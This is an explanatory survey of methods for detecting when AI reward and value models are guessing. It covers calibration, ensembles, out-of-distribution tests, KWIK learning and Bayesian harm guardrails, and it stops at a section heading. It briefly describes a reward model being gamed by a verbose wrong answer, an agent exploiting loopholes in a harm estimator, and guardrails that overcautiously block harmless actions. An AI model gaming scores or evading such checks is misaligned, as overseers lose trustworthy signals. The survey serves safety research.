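# Detecting when a learned value model is guessing: uncertainty estimates, ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution detection

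## When is a value model guessing?

A value model is a learned function that scores options by how good people would judge them to be. An option can be a paragraph of text, a clip of a robot moving or a plan for a holiday, and its score is a single number, with higher meaning better. Asking people to judge every option would cost too much, so engineers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a function to them and use its scores instead. Most experiments concern reward models, which are value models trained on human preferences and then used to train or steer an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

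A value model scores every option, including options unlike any that a person has judged. Human judgments firmly support some scores. Others are underdetermined, meaning that another model that fits the same judgments equally well would give a very different score. These scores are guesses, but they look the same as well-founded ones, so researchers have looked for other signals that would identify them.

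### From human choices to a score

People find it easier to compare two things than to grade one, and reward models usually learn from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then picked the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

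To turn choices into scores, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two options. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. A score gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scored option, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the function to make $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ small on average over the collected pairs. This quantity is 0.31 when the chosen option scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

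The formula assumes that every option has a single hidden strength, that a person's choice depends on the difference between two strengths plus random noise, and that the noise behaves the same way for every judge and every comparison. People violate these assumptions. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula requires that 88% prefer A to C. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a single set of scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. In human votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, the departure from zero was larger than sampling noise could explain.

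Xing also distinguishes two reasons for an even vote. The options may be close in value, or they may differ greatly in a way that a hurried judge misses, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a small gap in value in both cases. Collecting more votes is a poor remedy when judges miss the difference. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of the judges' attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

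### Why every option gets a score

The usual reward model is a language model with its last stage replaced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a network that turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and a small linear layer that combines the list into a single score. Any text produces a hidden state and therefore a score, and the model has no separate output to indicate that it has no basis for judging.

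In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human judges could mark two clips as equally good, which was recorded as an even split, or abstain by marking them as impossible to compare. The incomparable pairs were left out of the training data. That was sensible for fitting scores, but it meant the model was not trained on the only direct record of which comparisons people couldn't make.

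The size of a score also doesn't show whether the model is guessing. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing without the scores of other options. The probability applies to a pair of texts, so the textbook is imprecise when it describes reward models as outputting the probability that a text is "of high quality". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats a single score as a learned preference signal with no probabilistic meaning of its own, and recommends a further calibration step wherever confidence matters.

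The final sum also doesn't show how the model arrived at the score. An answer can score highly because it is right, or because it has the length and step-by-step layout that right answers had in the training pairs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an example from best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. One verbose answer, full of mathematical steps, reached the 99.8th percentile of all scored answers even though it was wrong and ignored the required format. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's own remedy, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can give a very high score without solid evidence.

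### Three kinds of not knowing

If a value model came with a confidence score, the score for an option could be low for at least three different reasons.

People may disagree about how good an option is. For example, half the guests at a wedding may find a joke in a speech charming and the other half find it insulting. Polling more guests gives a better estimate of the split but doesn't remove the disagreement.

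A value model may also be guessing because it has had too few examples. Suppose a recipe app has a household's ratings for two hundred pasta dishes and three curries, and has to score a fourth curry. Thirty more curry ratings would probably make its score reliable.

A value model may also be guessing because an option raises a consideration that the data don't cover. Someone who has booked summer flats for a family for years knows their taste in balconies, kitchens and distance from the sea. Now the family wants a flat for January. A listing resembles their old favourites in every respect that the ratings cover, but heating never affected a rating because nobody used it in August. More summer ratings wouldn't show how much the family values heating, so someone has to ask them.

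The three cases call for different responses. The third is the most awkward because the confidence figure might not be low, so the January flat can look like a safe choice.

Statisticians have names for part of this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the judgments themselves, as with the wedding joke, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with the curry, and more data could reduce it. The flat is epistemic too, but the data must be of a new kind. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured both in networks that estimate depth from photographs. As they trained on a quarter, then half, then all of one dataset, epistemic variance on that dataset's test photographs fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5.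 When they gave the fully trained network indoor scenes from an unrelated dataset, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance did not rise.

Their results are a little less clear-cut than their summary that only epistemic uncertainty identifies unfamiliar inputs. In a second task, labelling the parts of street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on unrelated indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264, although epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold. In the first task, the epistemic uncertainty of 4.87 on unrelated photographs was lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the data gave on familiar ones, so the raw figure is hard to interpret without a baseline for the same model.

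Research on value models has looked most closely at cases where people disagree. Reward models' scores often don't reflect this disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they split, and found that reward models predicted similarly decisive score gaps for both, even after training on every annotator's label. Part of the cause is that training usually reduces several opinions to one majority label, which can make a model overconfident on borderline texts, as *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out. In that paper's sarcasm data, four to six people labelled each text and on average 76% of them sided with the majority, so using only the majority label discarded the views of about a quarter of the annotators.

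Keeping every vote does not fully solve this. An even split can come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with firm and opposite views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices are not enough to identify which mixture of people produced them; that requires rankings of three or more answers. A milder, related case arises when several answers are equally correct and no preference is warranted. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, includes such questions to test whether a model still strongly prefers some of the correct answers over others.

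### Calibration

The standard way to judge a confidence figure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

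$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Take a reward model that picks the better answer in 100 pairs:

- It gives 50 of its picks a confidence of 0.9, and 40 are right (0.8). The gap is 0.10.
- It gives 30 picks a confidence of 0.7, and 21 are right (0.7). The gap is 0.
- It gives 20 picks a confidence of 0.6, and 9 are right (0.45). The gap is 0.15.
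- The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15.
- The expected calibration error is 0.08, or 8%.

The middle bin's gap of zero can hide a few guesses, because calibration is measured as an average over a set of cases. Suppose 24 of the bin's 30 pairs resemble the training data and the model gets 20 of them right, while the other six resemble nothing in the training data and it gets one right. The model still gets 21 of the 30 pairs right, so the gap is still zero.

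On familiar material, a model's confidence can match its accuracy well on average. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the large image networks of the day were more confident than they were accurate, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families are both accurate and well calibrated. Reward models can also reach low calibration error. *WildReward* (2026) treats the score gap between two answers as raw confidence and rescales it with two adjustable constants. It fitted the constants on half of a benchmark and measured a calibration error under 3% on the other half. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate on RewardBench 2. That measurement left out the questions with several equally good answers, because the calculation needs a single winner.

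The training and test halves of a benchmark come from the same source. Guo and colleagues state that their correction methods assume the training, validation and test data share one distribution. An option is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training examples, and a calibration error measured on other data is not guaranteed to hold for it.

### Noticing that the data allow two answers

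In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posed the general problem of training a system to detect, and report to its users, cases whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data". They called this inductive ambiguity identification, a name from an earlier MIRI research agenda.

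Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but only because the photographs of Soviet tanks all date from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, and it has learned to measure brightness. The details vary between tellings (in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the photographs show woods with and without a hidden tank), so it is best not to take the story as a report of a real experiment. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory photographed different types of bug on different days and ended up with a classifier that relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides.

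The rules "Soviet tanks are the ones that look Soviet" and "Soviet tanks are the ones in bright pictures" both fit the tank photographs perfectly, but they give different answers for an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that its training set has no Soviet tanks on a cloudy day and queries the user about which rule was meant. Ordinary testing does not reveal the ambiguity. In Soares's version, the classifier also does extremely well on photographs held back from training, because they share the same weather, and it could pass a calibration test on them for the same reason.

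Gaps in the training data can be harder to spot when a model is learning values. Soares imagines training data in which happy people get high ratings and suffering people get low ones. A simple rule that fits this data is to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, but that rule would also give high ratings to machines built to mimic happy people. The person assembling the data may never think to include such machines with a low rating.

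One way to make the idea precise is to keep every hypothesis that has done well on the training data and call an input ambiguous when those hypotheses disagree. Any theoretical guarantee that a learner will catch all such inputs depends on strict conditions. There are also two practical obstacles. First, the hypotheses must include the relevant variable. A classifier with no representation of light levels cannot be uncertain about whether they matter. Second, the training data leave a vast number of questions open, most of them irrelevant. Soares imagines a system that asks its operators about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether brains matter only long after the operators have lost interest.

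### Three candidate warnings

A flag is a warning not to rely on the score of a given option. Research on value models has three main candidate methods for raising one.

The estimate that takes the least compute is the model's own uncertainty, computed from a single model, either alongside its score or from the gap between two scores. Some methods try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A network that has learned to judge only by brightness may still have very low uncertainty about an American tank in full sun.

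Another is disagreement, the spread of an ensemble's scores for one option, usually measured as the standard deviation or variance. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task that differ in their starting weights, data, architecture or pretraining. Using one is the closest practical method to keeping all the surviving hypotheses, but it helps in the tank example only if some members have learned to detect tanks and others brightness. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained each member of an ensemble on a random resample of the comparisons, then sent people the pairs of clips on which the members' predictions varied most. They called the method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs without using disagreement.

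The last signal is unfamiliarity. An out-of-distribution test ignores the score and measures how far the option lies from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses such a test, which marked the wrong answer at the 99.8th percentile as out-of-distribution. The paper explains that the answer probably stood out because it broke the formatting rules that good answers in the training data followed. A wrong answer with the right formatting might well have passed the test.

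## Can a learner be guaranteed to know when it does not know?

Uncertainty estimates, disagreement scores and unfamiliarity tests can all fail to detect that a model is guessing, and none of them guarantees a limit on how often this happens. Learning theorists have studied a stricter setting where a learner may decline to answer, but every answer it gives must be right. Their proofs show which assumptions make such a learner possible and how many questions it may have to ask.

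### Accurate or silent

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, called the arrangement KWIK learning, after the initials of their title. The learner starts with a hypothesis class $H$, the set of functions that it treats as possible. The environment picks one of them, $h^*$, as the true function and keeps the choice hidden. In every round the environment presents an input $x$, and the learner either predicts a value or outputs the symbol $\bot$, which stands for "I don't know". After an "I don't know" the learner receives the true value, or a noisy observation of it. After a prediction it receives nothing. The learner must meet two conditions:

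- Every prediction lies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A single prediction outside the margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run is at most $\delta$.
- The number of "I don't know" outputs in a run stays within a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, which ideally grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$.

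Without the bound, a learner could satisfy the accuracy condition by always saying "I don't know". The definition allows the environment to choose inputs adversarially, so the guarantee, unlike a calibration error, also holds for new kinds of input. For a value model, the input is an option, the prediction is its score, and "I don't know" flags the option for a person to judge.

### Ruling out hypotheses

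The simplest case is a finite hypothesis class $H$ that contains the true function, with noise-free answers. The learner keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer so far, and computes each one's prediction for the new input. If the predictions all agree, they must be right, because the true function is in the version space. If any two differ, the learner outputs "I don't know", receives the true value and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner can output it at most $|H|-1$ times.

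Li and colleagues use the example of a bar to show how the version-space method needs fewer observations. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, a peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows that the bar has one of each but not who they are. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible crowds, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each crowd might need to see them all. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the version-space method needs at most 89 observations.

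Taylor and colleagues applied the method to their tank example. The two rules give different answers for an American tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs "I don't know". A single label then shows which rule is correct.

### A value function with three features

Linear functions have the form $h(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, with unknown weights $w$. There are infinitely many of them, so counting hypotheses gives no bound, but linear algebra does. The learner stores each input on which it output "I don't know", together with its true value. When a new input arrives, the learner checks whether it is a weighted sum of stored ones. If $x = \sum_i c_i x_i$, then

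$$w \cdot x = \sum_i c_i\,(w \cdot x_i) = \sum_i c_i\, y_i$$

whatever the true weights are, and the learner can answer with certainty. Otherwise the data leave the value of $x$ completely open, and the learner outputs "I don't know" and stores the new pair. No stored input is a weighted sum of the others, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ such inputs. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know" at most $d$ times.

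Suppose a value model scores each option by a weighted sum of three features: the happiness people report, their actual wellbeing, and their freedom. The training data contain two options, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), and people gave each a value of 1. The second option fixes $w_3 = 1$. Reported happiness and actual wellbeing are equal in both options, so the data fix only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the full set of weights could be $(t,\, 1-t,\, 1)$ for any number $t$. A new option, (1,0,1), describes people who are free and say they are happy but are not doing well. Its value is $1 + t$, so the data don't determine it.

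| Weights that fit the data | Value of (1,1,0) | Value of (0,0,1) | Value of (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1): only the report of happiness counts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (½, ½, 1): report and wellbeing count equally | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1, 1): only actual wellbeing counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2, 1): false reports of happiness are bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A regression that picks the smallest weights that fit the data would choose the second row and return 1.5 without any warning. The KWIK learner flags (1,0,1) because its first two entries differ, whereas every weighted sum of the training options has the form $(a, a, b)$. One label for this option then determines the weights. If people judge it to be worth 1, then $t = 0$, the weights are (0,1,1), and the learner can score every other option.

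The learner does not flag every option it has not seen. The option (1,1,1) was also missing from the original training data, but it is the sum of the two training options, so its value had to be 2.

The guarantee requires many more labels when the labels are noisy. To estimate the share of people who approve of a single option to within 0.1, with 95% reliability, the method in *Knows What It Knows* needs $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ judgments, or 185. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. For linear functions, noise raises the bound from $d$ labels to roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With three features and a margin of 0.1, that expression comes to 270,000, compared with three labels without noise. This is an upper bound for one method, so a better algorithm might need far fewer.

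### The true function has to be in the class

The proofs all assume that the true function is in the hypothesis class (the realisability assumption). Li and colleagues require the bound on the number of "I don't know" outputs to hold even when this assumption is false, but they do not require the predictions to be accurate in that case.

Suppose freedom makes wellbeing more valuable, so that the true value of an option is wellbeing plus freedom plus the product of the two. This function fits all three labels above, giving (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) a value of 1 each. But the linear learner predicts 2 for (1,1,1), whose true value is 3. It doesn't output "I don't know" because the three independent labels have used up its allowance of such outputs. It won't get a label that reveals the mistake later either, because it receives a label only after it outputs "I don't know".

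A missing feature has the same effect. If heating is not among the features, the January flat and a summer favourite can be identical as inputs, and the learner then gives the January flat the summer favourite's score.

A reward model would have the same problem. Its last layer is a linear function of the hidden state, so the linear KWIK learner could use the hidden state as its features. If the hidden state held 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 noise-free labels would fix the score of every possible text. After that the learner would never flag another text as unknown, and its scores would be right only if the value of a text really were a linear function of those 4,096 numbers.

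Li and colleagues listed the case where the true function lies outside the class as an open problem. According to Taylor and colleagues, agnostic KWIK learning, a variant Szita and Szepesvári introduced in 2011, handles some of these cases, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear functions.

### Why a richer class doesn't solve it

A hypothesis class rich enough that it surely contains the true value function will also contain hypotheses that fit the data so far but disagree about almost any new input.

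Li and colleagues give an example in which an "and" rule decides whether an input is positive. Suppose an option is acceptable only if it meets every requirement on a hidden list, drawn from 20 candidates. If an option meets exactly 10 of the 20, the hidden list might consist of exactly those 10, which would make the option acceptable, or it might include one more, which would make it unacceptable. If the learner asks and hears "unacceptable", it can rule out lists made up only of those 10 requirements, but that doesn't tell it whether an option that meets a different 10 is acceptable. There are 184,756 options that meet exactly 10, and if the hidden list contains all 20 requirements, the learner may have to ask about every one. A learner that guessed "unacceptable" whenever it was unsure would make at most 21 mistakes.

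Neural networks inherit this problem because a single artificial neuron can compute an "and" rule. A class of networks that includes such neurons therefore needs at least as many questions in the worst case as the "and" rules do. The counting bound doesn't help either. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the bound on the number of questions is a number with 4.8 million digits, which is too large to be useful. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions. Arbital's article *Reliable prediction* gives the same two examples of classes for which a bound is achievable.

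### Allowing a few mistakes

Much of the later theory allows some mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a model between KWIK learning and ordinary online learning, in which the learner may make a limited number of errors. For some infinite classes, this reduces how often the learner must abstain (decline to answer).

Several papers from 2026 study a mixed stream of inputs. Ordinary inputs come from one fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts others, with correct labels, to confuse the learner. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner into either on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes or on the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions over $T$ rounds. With $\alpha$ at one half, that is roughly a thousand mistakes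 or a thousand abstentions over a million rounds.

The learners in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) answer only when a wrong answer would rule out a substantial part of the version space. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives an explicit rule of this kind for a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The rule tracks a quantity $\Theta$, which measures the remaining ambiguity based on how likely it is that the surviving hypotheses can still label a random handful of inputs in every possible way. The learner answers only if a mistake would cut $\Theta$ by at least a quarter. At the start $\Theta$ is at most $(1+\beta)^d$, where $\beta$ sets the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible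 way. $\Theta$ cannot fall below 1 while the true function survives, so the learner can make at most $d \ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. For the rules with 20 candidate requirements, $d$ is 20, and with $\beta = 1$ the limit is 48 mistakes.

This is a large improvement on 184,756 questions, but it works only if 48 mistakes are tolerable. It also still assumes realisability, since the true function has to remain in the version space.

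### Questions about the wind

Even a learner whose class contains the true function can ask many questions about irrelevant features. Soares illustrates this objection with a system that asks about wind patterns and elevation long before it asks whether brains matter. Adding wind speed and elevation to the linear learner's three features raises the bound from three questions to five, because the algorithm treats an unexplored direction in the wind as no less uncertain than the difference between saying one is happy and being well. With a thousand irrelevant features, there could be 1,003 questions, and the bound for noisy labels would be about 37 million times larger.

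In the noise-free linear case, each irrelevant feature adds at most one question. A KWIK learner also asks only about options that come up. Arbital notes that a learner that composes its own questions may ask "weird" ones, and suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of what people ask. Restricting the learner to realistic questions doesn't answer Soares's objection, because real options often differ in wind and elevation.

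Soares suggests looking at how people learn concepts from a few examples, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues have studied. A child who has seen three horses doesn't ask whether the word "horse" excludes one particular breed, because some ways of generalising seem far more natural to people than others. Soares also suggests that a system with a good model of its operators may already have the information to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes, though he adds that the difficulty would be designing it to use this information correctly. Either way, the learner needs some ranking of which ambiguities are plausible, and the KWIK definition doesn't include one. A Bayesian learner has one in its prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. The guarantee then depends on the prior, because a learner whose prior gives too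 little weight to a distinction that matters may not ask about it.

### Pessimism in place of certainty

A learner that flags an unknown value still needs a rule for what to do next. Li and colleagues developed KWIK learning partly for exploration. In their route-finding example, the agent provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, which leads it to try the road. Where a trial could do lasting harm, it is safer to assume that the cost is high.

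*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent designed on that principle. The agent assigns a probability to each model in a countable set of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions, and it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a chosen fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95%, and looks for the plan whose worst case across those models is best. It lets a mentor, who may be a human, act in its place when a guess at the mentor's policy, sampled from its beliefs, looks clearly better than this pessimistic plan, or when the pessimistic plan has a value of zero.

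Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are both in the sets that the agent considers. They then prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that a program could recognise $E$ within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

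$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses an altered copy of $\mu$ in which reward stops forever once $E$ happens, and $c_E$ is the copy's prior probability relative to that of $\mu$. The copy and $\mu$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then can make the copy less probable relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent consults, and the agent avoids $E$ or leaves the choice to the mentor, even if nobody has described $E$ in advance.

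The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the altered copy is a hundredth as probable as the true model, keeping the risk below 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999995. The theorem also applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties, since an altered copy exists for each. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and their performance results hold only in the limit.

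*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes an ordinary Bayesian imitator of a trusted person as following, in effect, the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and a pessimistic imitator as following "Don't do anything I might never do".

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to decide whether to block a single action. It considers a set of theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though it is not known which. The highest harm estimate from these theories is never lower than the correct theory's estimate, whereas the average can be.

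Since real theories differ in plausibility, the paper ranks them by posterior probability, their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in this set at every step. As long as it does, the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. This guarantee does not require the data to be independent samples from one distribution.

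In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 actions, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the possible rules.

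Soares's objection also applies here, in the form of overcaution. A theory that windy days are dangerous can fit any amount of data from calm days, and it blocks actions that are harmless. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also warn that the posterior is hard to compute, and that an agent could find loopholes in a neural network that approximates it.

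The paper also has an example similar to the three-feature one, in which one theory defines harm as what actually happens and another as what gets recorded. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so data can't change their relative odds. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can work without selecting one.

Like KWIK learning, the bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. If it isn't, and the data are independent samples, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. The real harm can then exceed a bound based on the harm those candidates predict.

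Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments. They prove that in general any learner either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They get around this result with two assumptions. First, the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Second, if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation instead of asking again, its loss is at most proportional to the distance between the situations. Under these assumptions, both the rate of questions and the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor fall to zero as the run gets longer. The distance can use any set of features that captures whatever makes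 the right action change. For example, a distance that ignored heating would treat the January flat as similar to the summer ones.

More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a neural network to approximate Bayesian posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of staying silent. The paper's theorem states that, under assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a network that causes harm through many coordinated underestimates of risk. This guarantee is relative to the posterior that the available data support. It does not ensure that the data are sufficient to reveal a hazard, and the paper excludes harm from honest mistakes due to missing data.

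## How is a value model's uncertainty measured, and does it track error?

A neural reward model has too many possible weight settings to track every one that fits the data, so engineers approximate by training a handful of models or computing a probability distribution over the weights of one layer. The guarantees of the idealised learners don't carry over to these approximations, and only experiments can show whether their uncertainty is high where the scores are wrong.

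### From a score to an interval

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, describes the common methods in a single form. Each method gives an answer $x$ a score $r(x)$ and an uncertainty $u(x)$, which define the interval $r(x) \pm \beta\,u(x)$, where the user chooses $\beta$. The lower end of the interval is the lower confidence bound. A preference between two answers counts as confident only if their intervals do not overlap.

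With an ensemble of $K$ members, the score is the mean and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x), \qquad u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x) - r(x)\big)^2}.$$

The most thorough version trains $K$ complete models, but this is expensive. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put the storage for ten copies of a small open model, Gemma-2B, at about 90 GB. Cheaper versions share most of the network:

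- Small heads. One frozen language model produces the hidden state, and several small networks turn it into scores. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each.
- Low-rank adapters. Each member keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. *RewardUQ* uses eight adapters of this rank.
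- Dropout at test time. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. If it stays on afterwards, every pass over the same option gives a slightly different score, and 20 passes serve as 20 members.

*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a chatbot after preference training. An answer's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after that training to its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

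Ensemble members that share a network and are trained on the same data may become nearly identical. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each small head close to its random starting weights.

### Uncertainty from a single linear layer

A Bayesian linear head needs only one model. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, $r(x) = \theta \cdot z$, as in most reward models, but the method keeps a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. Before training, each weight has a bell-shaped distribution with variance $1/\lambda$. After training, another bell-shaped distribution, centred on the best-fitting weights, approximates what the data leave open. Its width depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move, which a matrix $H$ records:

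$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers in training pair $i$. The factor $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the human choice, gives more weight to pairs with $p_i$ near ½. *RewardUQ* sets every $w_i$ to 1 to save computation. Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ never exceeds ¼, this simplification at least halves the estimated uncertainty wherever data are plentiful.

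The earlier example with three features (reported happiness, actual wellbeing and freedom) shows what the formula does. Suppose there are 100 comparisons in which the chosen option is one unit better on both reported happiness and wellbeing, and 100 in which it is one unit better on freedom. With $\lambda = 1$ and every $w_i = 1$,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 & 0 \\ 100 & 101 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 101 \end{pmatrix}.$$

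| Option | Uncertainty with 100 comparisons of each kind | With 1,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The option (1,0,1), where people say they are happy but are not doing well, is about seven times as uncertain as (1,1,0). Ten times as much data of the same kind barely lowers its uncertainty, because reported happiness and wellbeing still always rise and fall together. Adding ten comparisons in which one option has higher reported happiness and the other has higher wellbeing, a difference of (1,−1,0), would lower the uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.19.

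This is close to what the KWIK learner does with the same data, except that the output here is a number instead of "I don't know". Both miss anything that the hidden state leaves out.

### Removing the arbitrary constant

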